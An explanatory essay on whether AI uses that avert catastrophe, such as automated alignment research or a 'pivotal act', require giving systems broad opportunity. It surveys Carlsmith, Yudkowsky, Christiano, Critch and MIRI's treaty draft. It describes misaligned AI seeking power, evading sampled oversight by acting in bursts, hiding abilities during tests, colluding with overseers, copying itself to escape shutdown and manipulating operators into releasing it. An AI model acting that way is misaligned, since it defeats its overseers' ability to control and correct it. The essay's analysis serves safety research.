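# Do defensive and alignment-solving uses of AI require high-opportunity deployment?

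## The argument that safety work needs widely empowered AI

Much AI safety research deals with the risk that developers build a system that surpasses people at science, strategy or engineering but has goals they did not intend, and that it uses its abilities to gain power nobody meant it to have. A system is misaligned if its goals lead it into competent but unintended behaviour. The two broad remedies are to try to give the system goals that are safe to act on, and to restrict what it can do so that bad goals would cause little harm. Restriction can work even if the developers are wrong about the system's goals.

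Many people who take this failure seriously also hope to use advanced AI against it. AI systems might do the research that makes later systems safe, repair the software flaws that a hostile system would exploit, or stop reckless projects elsewhere. These uses conflict with restricting AI, since a system without a network connection cannot defend a network. If only a system with wide freedom to act can do this work, then nobody can have both the work and the safety that comes from tight restriction.

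### Six premises and three things to control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the case for worry in six premises about the world by 2070. Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
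2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they met in use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do meet inputs on which they seek power, with high impact: more than a trillion dollars of damage between them, say.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
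6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

He first estimated a chance of about 5 percent that all six hold, described the estimate as highly unstable, and raised it above 10 percent in May 2022.

The phrase about inputs restricts the third premise. Carlsmith defines an input as information that reaches a system through the channels its designers intended. A fully PS-aligned system (PS stands for power-seeking) would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input. A practically PS-aligned system does not do so on the inputs it actually receives, whatever it would do on others. Both kinds of system can still misbehave in other ways. If the controller of an electrical grid sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, when its designers meant it to serve town B too, it is misaligned and perhaps harmful,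 but it does not threaten the human future. That would change if it broke into other computers to improve its routing, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

To achieve practical alignment, developers must build a system whose objectives do not lead to unintended power-seeking on some set of inputs, X, and they must keep its inputs within X. The larger X is, the less safety depends on restricting inputs, and a fully aligned system would need no such restrictions. Carlsmith considers a system that would seize power in some possible circumstances a red flag about the project. But he says that practical alignment is what matters in the end, and a system with restricted inputs might meet that standard without being fully aligned.

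Developers can work on three things: the system's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. Objectives are hard to set because training signals are stand-ins for what people want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. Even with an accurate signal, a system may learn a different goal from the intended one. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, the system may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits.

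Limiting capabilities is easier to imagine. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems far less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. But narrow skill can still be deadly, since a system good at biology might design a virus. Developers also have strong incentives to keep raising capability, so a safety method that works only below a certain level becomes obsolete.

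Control of circumstances is the most familiar, because societies already depend on it. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Without having to reform Bob's character, the employer pays him for the job, keeps him out of the company bank account, and counts on the law and social pressure to make theft unattractive. These measures limit Bob's options (what he could do if he tried) and shape his incentives (which options he has reason to choose). How well they work depends on Bob's abilities. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without the employer knowing, and if he expected to escape detection, he would have less to fear from the law. The controls around an AI system therefore have to improve as the system does, although other AI systems may help to supply them.

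### One model in three settings

Capability is what a system could do if given the means. Opportunity is everything its circumstances let it do: what it can read, change, spend and command, whom it can persuade, and for how long and in how many copies it can run. An affordance is one item of opportunity, such as internet access or permission to run code. The distinction is easiest to see when the model stays the same. Suppose a hospital wants help with its patient-records software and has a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in programs.

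In the first setting, the model runs offline and produces only text. It receives a copy of the source code, describes a flaw and proposes a repair. It cannot find out whether the repair works, and nothing changes at the hospital until an engineer reads the proposal and acts on it.

In the second setting, the model can run code in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to other machines. It can fill the records software with invented patient data, attack it, fix it and try again several hundred times overnight. This makes the model much more useful, and as long as the sandbox stays isolated, the results still reach the hospital only when a person transfers them.

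In the third setting, the model has administrator rights on the live network. It can install a repair seconds after finding the flaw, but it can also read every patient's record, create accounts that outlast its task, switch off the logs and send data outside the network. This is high-opportunity deployment because the model, though no more skilled than it was offline, has enough affordances that it could do serious harm or gain serious power if it were misaligned.

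The boundaries between these settings are less firm than they look. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it has real-world influence, even if that influence runs through people who follow its instructions. An offline adviser that only produces text therefore has a good deal of opportunity if the hospital adopts its every recommendation. Greater capability can also increase opportunity, since an AI that is good enough at hacking may gain nearly as much access from inside the sandbox as it would have on the live network.

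### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on restriction can now take a compact form.

1. Avoiding catastrophe requires some use of AI; call it U.
2. U requires high capability.
3. U requires high opportunity.
4. A misaligned system with both high capability and high opportunity could seize power.

Restriction alone therefore cannot provide both safety and U. Getting both also requires good grounds for trusting the system's motives.

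Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, lists a close relative of this argument among three core objections to using AI labour on the safety problem. Systems capable and empowered enough to help, the objection runs, would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so developers would need a good deal of alignment before they could use them safely. If that is right, the plan of asking AI to solve alignment is circular, or nearly so. (The other two objections are that people will be unable to evaluate the help they receive, and that power-seeking systems will sabotage safety work in particular.)

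The strength of the argument depends partly on the scope of "some use". If several uses would each be enough to avoid catastrophe, the argument fails if even one of them is low-opportunity. The premise about high opportunity must also hold for combinations of uses that would together be enough. Carlsmith doubts that safety must come from a pivotal act, a single large act that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world; many small improvements by different people and systems might add up to the same result.

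The argument also depends on what "high opportunity" means. If it means "enough affordances to seize power", the fourth premise is true almost by definition, and the dispute is over whether U needs that much. If it means something milder, such as internet access and a budget, it is easier to believe that U requires it, but whether a misaligned system could use it to seize power becomes a factual question about that system and its surroundings. The argument is invalid if it uses the milder meaning in the third premise and the stronger one in the fourth.

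### What each reply denies

Those who favour a long halt in AI development deny the first premise. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, held in early 2024 that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, but should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Their plan does not require advanced AI, though it probably requires a sustained global pause. Carlsmith replies that AI labour is likely to speed up capabilities work enormously, and that safety research without comparable help will fall behind unless governments and companies show great restraint for a long time, which he doubts they will. The disagreement is therefore mostly about politics, and someone could accept his forecast and still think a pause is the better policy. Developers meanwhile plan as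 if the first premise were true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes on its alignment science blog that it is plausibly within a couple of years of models that could automate much of AI research and development. It expects such systems to take on the first "load-bearing" autonomous alignment projects if the field comes to rely on them. This is evidence of what developers intend, but does not establish that the work could not be done another way.

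A second kind of reply is that U does not need the dangerous kind of high capability. In an essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith says it is probably possible to get a large amount of useful cognitive labour from systems that do not plan coherently, do not understand their own situation, or care only about short periods. He had already written in his 2021 report that it would be a substantial comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, he thinks there are deep reasons why it would be dangerous to train an AI to do scientific research that makes a real difference, including alignment research. If Soares is right, restrictions on how an AI is used come late, because the danger starts during training.

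The replies to the third premise bear most directly on restriction. An employer can get good work out of Bob without giving him access to the bank account, and a laboratory may be able to get good research out of an AI without giving it access to a live network. The laboratory can test results before anyone uses them, keep experiments inside a sandbox, or use decomposition, which divides a task into parts small enough for restricted systems to do and for someone to check. How far this goes depends on the use. Carlsmith imagines a species of engineered chimpanzee, cleverer than humans, that will produce vaccine designs or winning political strategies in return for food and entertainment. Testing before use is easier for a vaccine, which can be held back until trials are over, than for a political strategy, which proves its worth only in the campaign. Carlsmith uses the example to make a different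 point, that people who see such useful work will find it harder and harder to refuse the chimpanzees real influence. This is a fair warning about restriction in practice, since even when a task does not need high opportunity, a developer may grant it because a competitor has.

*Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* argues that AI-assisted research will not be both safe and much faster than research today, because it will be difficult to get useful work from misaligned systems while keeping them from unwanted actions. The argument does not rule out slow, closely supervised assistance.

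People who expect the world to resist can reject the fourth premise. If defenders use AI to secure most software, watch for rogue systems and prepare for biological attack, a misaligned system with many affordances might still fail. Much depends on how early someone notices. A laboratory can shut down a system that it catches opening a Bitcoin wallet, but it may not be able to shut down one that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

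People who expect alignment to succeed can accept all four premises and the conclusion. They can agree that U requires a capable system with wide opportunity, and rely on the system's motives.

### Systems that are useful and still containable

Carlsmith defends a position between full trust and full restriction. It starts from the idea of a rogue option, a way for a system to seek power against its developers' intentions. A system can have such an option without taking it. Carlsmith compares the system to an employee who is deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Success would bring her about 10 million dollars and a life on the run, she would have to lie and steal to get there, and failure might mean prison. She weighs all this against going on with her job.

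Carlsmith gives the comparison in words and a diagram. In symbols, the rogue option wins roughly when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is the chance of success, A the value she puts on the pay-out, I her dislike of what she must do to reach it, F her dislike of failing, and S her satisfaction with staying honest. Restricting rogue options means lowering p, or removing the option altogether. Motivation control, which is Carlsmith's term for shaping what a system wants, works on the values. The formula also shows why much of the older literature was so pessimistic. It pictured a superintelligence able to take over the world easily and in many different ways. Then p is close to 1, the fear of failure drops out, and with so many routes available the system can choose one it has little objection to. All that remains is whether A exceeds S.

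Most systems will not be in that position, and Carlsmith builds on this. He describes a "sweet spot" of capability where systems can greatly improve humanity's position, through safety research, better risk assessment or help in restraining dangerous development, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Better security and monitoring can therefore bring a system into this range without making it weaker. The plan is to reach the range, stay in it as long as possible, and spend the time on safety work. The use he values most is automated alignment research, for which the milestone is an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does such research at or above the level of top human experts. If systems in this range exist, the premises of the numbered argument cannot all be true of them, because they are capable enough for U and can have the opportunity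 U requires without being able to seize power.

Carlsmith says it is uncertain whether this range exists. AI might become able to disempower humanity at the same time as it becomes able to help, or even earlier. Progress might be so fast that developers pass through the range almost immediately, or they might have the right systems but fail to get the useful work out of them. In the discussion under the essay, a reader named John objects that the term "safe range" doesn't specify whose range it is, since everyone's survival depends on all developers, not just one. Carlsmith replies that he chose simplicity over a fuller model. John accepts treating capability as a single quantity, calling it an oversimplification but reasonable in a toy model. That simplification matters here because a system may be excellent at hacking but mediocre at science, and could then be dangerous before it is useful.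 The reverse is also possible. Carlsmith allows that different uses may have different ranges, with help in negotiation perhaps needing less capability than alignment research, so one overall answer is unlikely.

For superintelligence he is much more doubtful. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith gives as his main reason what he calls superhuman strategies: ways of seeking power that people could not have thought of beforehand, or could not recognise as harmful while they were under way. Nobody can close off a route that nobody has imagined. Limits on capability give little help here, because a superintelligence is by definition vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Four further difficulties make matters worse:

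- Oversight is expensive, so overseers may check only a sample of actions. If they check one action in ten at random and a plan needs five actions, the chance that they look at none of the five is 0.9 to the fifth power, about 59 percent.
- Oversight takes time, and a system can concentrate its harmful actions in a short burst.
- The system may work against the controls, for instance by hiding its abilities during tests.
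- People understand little of what happens inside these models.

Carlsmith expects that blocking superhuman strategies would take superhuman help. If developers can build that help up from people and weaker systems they already trust, oversight might work even on a superintelligence. If they must rely on overseers they do not trust, the overseers may collude with the system they oversee, and preventing that collusion raises the same problem again. Developers can plant false examples of bad behaviour to see whether the overseers report them, which Carlsmith thinks is useful but far from sufficient. He concludes that developers should rely on restriction mainly with early, weaker systems, and only for a time, while those systems help to build a mature science of motivation control.

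This reasoning is conceptual and does not measure how many superhuman strategies would work against, for example, a machine with no network connection and one narrow text channel. Carlsmith grants that a strong natural advantage for defence would change his assessment. He also thinks partial restriction has some value, since a lower chance of success makes going rogue less attractive to an AI even when it remains possible.

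High-opportunity deployment is also difficult, because once a system has options that would let it take over, developers depend on it to decline them. They cannot test for this directly without risking a takeover, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". The practical standard requires the system to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, but as capability grows, fewer inputs are safe to test on unless restrictions grow with it.

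### Five questions about any proposed use

Whether a particular use needs high opportunity is a matter of detail, and five questions bring out most of it.

1. What must the system read? Access to information looks harmless next to the power to act. Yet a sophisticated system may infer strategically important facts from material that seemed innocent to the people who supplied it, and some tasks need plainly sensitive material, such as a company's passwords or a laboratory's plans for monitoring its own models.

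2. What must the system be able to change? This includes files and machines, and also money, other AI systems and the decisions of people who take its advice. A use that ends in a document needs less than one that ends in an altered network.

3. Can anyone check the output before it takes effect? An output check, by people, experiment or proof, lets developers use work whose author they do not trust. It is only as good as the checkers' grasp of the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so that AI agents could produce convincing and catastrophically misleading safety assessments without any intention to deceive.

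4. How fast must the system act? A check that takes a week costs little in a research programme that lasts years. If the task allows only seconds, a person cannot approve each step, and someone has to grant the authority in advance.

5. Who is working against it? An opponent can set the pace, hide information and punish delay, all of which push towards giving the system more freedom. A mathematical problem does none of this. But if the system is itself scheming, that is, behaving well or sabotaging work unseen as part of a plan to gain power later, then its overseers have an opponent even in the quietest research task, and the freedom they grant goes to the other side.

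## A pivotal act: one AI system used to stop all others

The most demanding safety use proposed for AI is to have one system stop every other dangerous project. If avoiding catastrophe requires this, the premise about high opportunity hardly needs further argument, since a system able to shut down laboratories around the world could do almost anything else too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that avoiding catastrophe does require something like this. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the full range of human mental abilities. Half a dozen of the points form one argument.

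### Why a safe but weak system changes nothing

The argument for a pivotal act starts from Yudkowsky's estimate that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the chips are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If all the big developers hold back together, weaker ones will still gain the same ability later. He allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software, but in 2022 he did not treat it as an available option.

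Yudkowsky argues that it is not enough for a cautious developer to build only a "passively safe" system, his term for one too weak to do great harm even if it is misaligned. He says a sponge is passively safe too, but it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a rival, from destroying the world six months later. People often ask him why developers can't use AI only for some harmless-looking task. He nearly always answers that the task requires dangerous abilities or that doing it would not stop the rival.

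So while only a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act that stops all the others. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, uses the term more broadly, for any event that drastically raises the chance of a good outcome. Making people far more intelligent would count, even though it doesn't directly stop anyone, but curing cancer or raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent would not. The definition is strict because people could otherwise argue that almost any research is pivotal by citing a long chain of indirect benefits.

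Yudkowsky then argues that no system able to perform such an act is passively safe. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its designers' precautions keep working. Developers also can't make it reliable through practice. They can let a system fail millions of times at a cheap task in a safe setting, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at disabling the world's computers, if only because other people would notice. Its skill and good behaviour therefore have to carry over from easier tasks to an act it has never practised.

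His standard for good behaviour is low. He would accept a system that carried out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In the terms of the four-premise argument, the rivals make some use of AI necessary, an act this large requires high capability and high opportunity, and the developers are left relying on the system's motives.

### An example he does not advocate

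Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most AI systems. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in September 2021, he gave a fuller version, in which an AI builds self-replicating machines of molecular size and releases them into the open air to melt every GPU and nothing else. (Richard Ngo, the other party to the debate, is an AI researcher who was more hopeful.)

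He says he does not advocate this. The machines would have to work in the messy outdoor world, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act would need, and because every act he thinks would work lies outside what respectable politics will discuss. If challenged for proposing this one, he can truthfully say that he isn't. He told Ngo that he had in mind an act that would be easier to align, but he did not name it. His estimate is therefore hard to check, because readers have to take his word that the unnamed act needs nearly as much power as the named one.

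Still, the example illustrates how much a pivotal act demands of an AI system. The system has to find the world's chips and send machines across borders into private buildings. It must finish before the chips' owners, who include most large companies and governments, respond. No one can test the operation beforehand at anything like full scale. A restricted system might supply only the plan and leave people to carry it out, but Yudkowsky counts any output from a powerful misaligned system as a way for it to affect the world.

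Ngo suggested a less drastic pivotal act, which was to build an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than the nanotechnology, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He said that anyone able to do that safely should perform some other pivotal act first. Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems should be safer than achieving outcomes in the world. They did not settle this disagreement, which matters a great deal for the plan to automate alignment research, because in Yudkowsky's view that plan would not avoid the dangers of a pivotal act.

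### Are there no weak pivotal acts?

A pivotal weak act would be a pivotal act that a passively safe system could perform. Yudkowsky says that none exists and that there is no reason one should. His brief argument is clearest when restated as a dilemma. Suppose someone proposes an act that would stop all dangerous AI projects with a weak system's help.

1. Either people could perform the act without AI, or they could not.
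2. If they could, they can do it now and have no need to wait for AI. But no one has found an act like that, and the people who would have to be stopped are about as able as those trying to stop them.
3. If they could not, the system must do something that people could not work out for themselves. A system that can do so, on a matter this large, is dangerous if it is misaligned.
4. So the act either needs no AI or needs AI that is not passively safe.

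The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, accepts most of Yudkowsky's list but is less sure of the second step. He argues that people are capable of dangerous thinking without AI, so they might perform a pivotal act themselves, and that anyone who found one would have good reason not to publish it. He also considers a long, fruitless public search weaker evidence than it looks, because people who think alike tend to miss the same things. He is even less convinced that rivals would catch up within two years, since the leading developer might hold a secret or simply be more competent.

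The second step has another gap, because "could" may mean only that people have the means, or also that enough of them are willing. Governments could close every large data centre next month if they agreed to. They have not agreed, but a weak system might help them do so, for example by showing officials what AI can already do. Yudkowsky mocks a similar proposal, in which GPT-4 improves public debate by posting well-sourced arguments on Twitter. He says this would be cool but would not stop Facebook. He is probably right about the tweets, but his example does not show that no evidence could move a government.

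The third step has the more serious weakness. It moves from "people could not do this" to "people could not work out how to do this", but a lot of work is beyond people only because there is too much of it. Suppose inspectors have to read an hourly activity log from each of 2,000 data centres, and each log takes a trained person an hour. That comes to 48,000 hours of reading a day, or 6,000 inspectors on eight-hour shifts. No government has 6,000 such inspectors available, but an ordinary inspector could read any one of the logs, so enough copies of a model no cleverer than an inspector could read them all.

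Yudkowsky's writing suggests that this kind of help could matter. He says in his preamble that nothing about alignment is impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. On this account, people mainly lack time and safe opportunities to fail, and ordinary thinking done faster would at least give them more time. In an Arbital example that makes the same assumption, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each gets about 190 years of thought in a calendar week. The copies are no cleverer than the originals, but the entry counts the event as pivotal because it changes the odds so much. The example shows that speed alone could be decisive, although the act is hardly weak, since the AI that does the scanning has to build and deploy nanotechnology.

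Yudkowsky could make three replies. First, extra labour does not remove opposition, and a rival who wants to keep building AI can buy the same labour. Second, a very large number of copies with access to important systems together have a good deal of opportunity, even if each copy is modest. Third, slow work has to finish before somebody else builds the dangerous system.

The reply about opposition is the hardest one to answer when the goal is to stop an unwilling rival. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument against relying on a single quick act to stop determined opponents. It is a much weaker argument that safe systems cannot contribute at all, because research and inspection often depend more on the amount of labour available than on exceptional ability.

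### Many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, questions whether safety needs a single act at all. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are, and use up what he calls "free energy", the resources and openings that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. The total risk could fall a long way without any one contribution being decisive.

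If the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, and each of five measures removes a fifth of whatever risk remains, the risk falls to 0.3 × 0.8⁵, or about 10 percent. But Yudkowsky's point about rivals implies that these measures must also reduce the risk from careless projects. If fifty projects each run an independent 2 percent risk of ending the world, the chance that none does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, and one more careful laboratory hardly changes that. All three of Christiano's contributions could reduce the risk from careless projects. Other laboratories can adopt published alignment methods, frightening evidence can change the law for everyone, and a rogue system has less to seize if others have already claimed the available resources.

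Christiano also disputes the claim that training on small, safe tasks could not prepare a system for a huge one. He expects early systems to learn skills on tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, alongside many people at first. A system can often fail a thousand times at the components of a large engineering project, though it could not at a pivotal act itself. Christiano says that he offers most of these disagreements without detailed argument, so they show where an informed critic disagrees with Yudkowsky more than they settle who is right.

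### Who would hold the power

Christiano also objects on political grounds. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would give one laboratory overwhelming force to use for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers, but that force would also let it dictate a new world order. Existing states would see this as a threat to their existence, and Christiano says they would be right. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly and how strongly governments would respond. In his view, preferring this route to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about the details of government.

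He grants that a policy strong enough to work would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he puts its chances well above Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chances of survival. This counts against the pivotal act, because someone who expects the AI route to fail almost every time should take even a poor political chance seriously.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that planning a pivotal act can do harm even if the act never happens. He considers an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all its competitors by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running mass media campaigns or making threats. It must hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and, as the staff grows, with one another. When employees leave and talk, competitors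 learn that the institution is willing to break into their premises. They grow afraid and take more risks to get to AGI first. Once the institution has the technology, it feels pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop it.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. He denies that the first laboratory to build AGI must therefore stop the others by force. Long before building AGI, he argues, the laboratory will have developed other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can then help with regulation. He agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as a device that emits an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

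Readers pressed him on whether the outsiders would listen. One wrote that everyone who talks about pivotal acts is imagining a world in which most organisations remain unconcerned, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another described a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group with unlimited ability of one kind would need none of the other, but any realistic strategy needs some of both. On this view, the more political ability a group has, the less its AI has to do and the less freedom the AI needs.

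Critch developed his alternative two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which separates an outcome from the way people reach it. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down hardware running rogue AI. Creating it would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built and installed parts of it. He thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and more practical because it does not alarm everyone at once, though he does not predict that it will succeed. He also quotes Yudkowsky's denial that weak pivotal acts exist and agrees with it, but draws the opposite lesson, that if no single actor can bring about the outcome safely, none should try.

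In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that Critch's version sounded less scary only because it was vaguer. Another reader asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

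This answers the example well, because enforcement against unwilling parties needs monitoring and force whether one laboratory or fifty governments carry it out. It answers the distinction between an act and a process less well, because when many institutions share the power, each can refuse to take part, and they can correct a mistake in one region before repeating it elsewhere. Most importantly for the question of opportunity, none of them needs to hand the whole job to an AI.

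### MIRI's case for an international halt

MIRI now argues for stopping AI development by treaty. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says that since changing strategy in 2024, the organization has worked to inform policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. It also mentions an article in *The Hill* that called on the US government to lead the coordination. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

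Their estimates bear out the worry about rivals. If the United States paused alone, they think, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the rule on others, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the draft covers the whole world. It limits training by counting FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that go into a training run:

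- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025.

To enforce the limits, states would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold savings a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years and could then go unmonitored. A MIRI analysis of December 2025 suggests that the rate for catching up with existing systems might be as high as sixtyfold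 a year, which would shorten the four years to about thirteen months.

This draft puts into legal text the exception that Yudkowsky allowed in 2022, a stop to both hardware and software progress. It also answers the questions he put to Critch. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a technical body staffed by the member states would track the chips and inspect the facilities. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans and, in an emergency or if those measures failed, with narrow cyber or military attacks. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would review whether any such attack was necessary and proportionate. The draft divides the process among institutions, as Critch recommended, and is as open about force as Yudkowsky demanded. Arbital had listed a world government that monitors dangerous technologies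 as a borderline case of a pivotal event.

The treaty has large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up useful AI capabilities and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also say that the political will for a treaty does not exist, and they repeated this when they published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI has since written that a global conversation on AI has begun, citing several incidents with rogue AI and calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. This conversation is still far from an agreement to put inspectors in every large data centre.

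### What a halt does to the first premise

If states can maintain a halt until people know how to build superhuman systems safely, then avoiding catastrophe does not require any use of AI, and the first premise is false. The halt would still require monitoring and the threat of force, but officials and inspectors would provide these, so nobody would have to give a powerful AI the freedom to act against everyone else.

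Christiano prefers policy to a pivotal act, but even he lists deciding not to build powerful AI as a hard problem, because it needs a kind of international cooperation that has often failed when the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a system that can automate AI research. Once such a system exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. If a halt began to fail, leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The first premise would then apply again, and leaders would be under pressure to trust whatever system was ready.

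A successful halt would also end at some point. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of successes in alignment research and a cautious development project under global monitoring. That project would eventually have to decide how much freedom to give its systems, but it would have more knowledge and no competitor six months behind.

In the meantime people could keep using today's AI, and the treaty's technical body could authorise some specialised training for narrow safety purposes. Yudkowsky objected to weak systems because rivals would overtake any developer who relied on them. A halt that held would stop those rivals too, so a restricted system that helped researchers slowly, with people checking each result, would have enough time to be useful.

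## AI that answers, predicts or proves but does not act

Even if a halt gave researchers time to work with restricted systems, they would have to decide how tight the restrictions could be. Some proposals restrict the AI almost completely. It has no network connection, budget or tools, and can only produce an answer in the form of a number, a choice, a forecast or a proof. If such answers are enough for at least one use that averts catastrophe, the premise that these uses require high-opportunity deployment is false.

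### Two designs for an oracle

An AI that can only answer questions, which researchers call an oracle, can still affect the world because people read its answers and act on them. A clever enough oracle might talk its operators into releasing it, or give advice that leads to its release in a way they don't notice. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escape brings it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of its possible answers leads to escape. They propose two designs meant to be safe and useful even under these assumptions.

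The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. An episode runs as follows:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer. On rare, random occasions the set-up hides it, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
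4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer.

In symbols, let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I a marker that equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when a forecaster gives its true expectation. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². Averaged over erasures, this equals

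−Var(F | erasure) − (E[F | erasure] − o)²

The oracle cannot change the first term, because nobody reads o. It makes the second term zero by answering with the expected value of F given an erasure. The answer people receive is therefore a forecast of F for the case where nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was hidden from the public (an erasure), the companies earned between 0 and 25. When it was published, investors and customers reacted, and a company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned anyway plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones. If a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, it earned 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts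 would do best to forecast 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle's published forecasts are less accurate because it has no incentive to influence profits.

An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer has an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to use its predictions to prevent them from coming true. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the hypothetical world that the system uses for planning.

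The original design places two awkward conditions on its users. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must actually test the treatment whenever an erasure happens, or the automatic system will have no result to score the answer against. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

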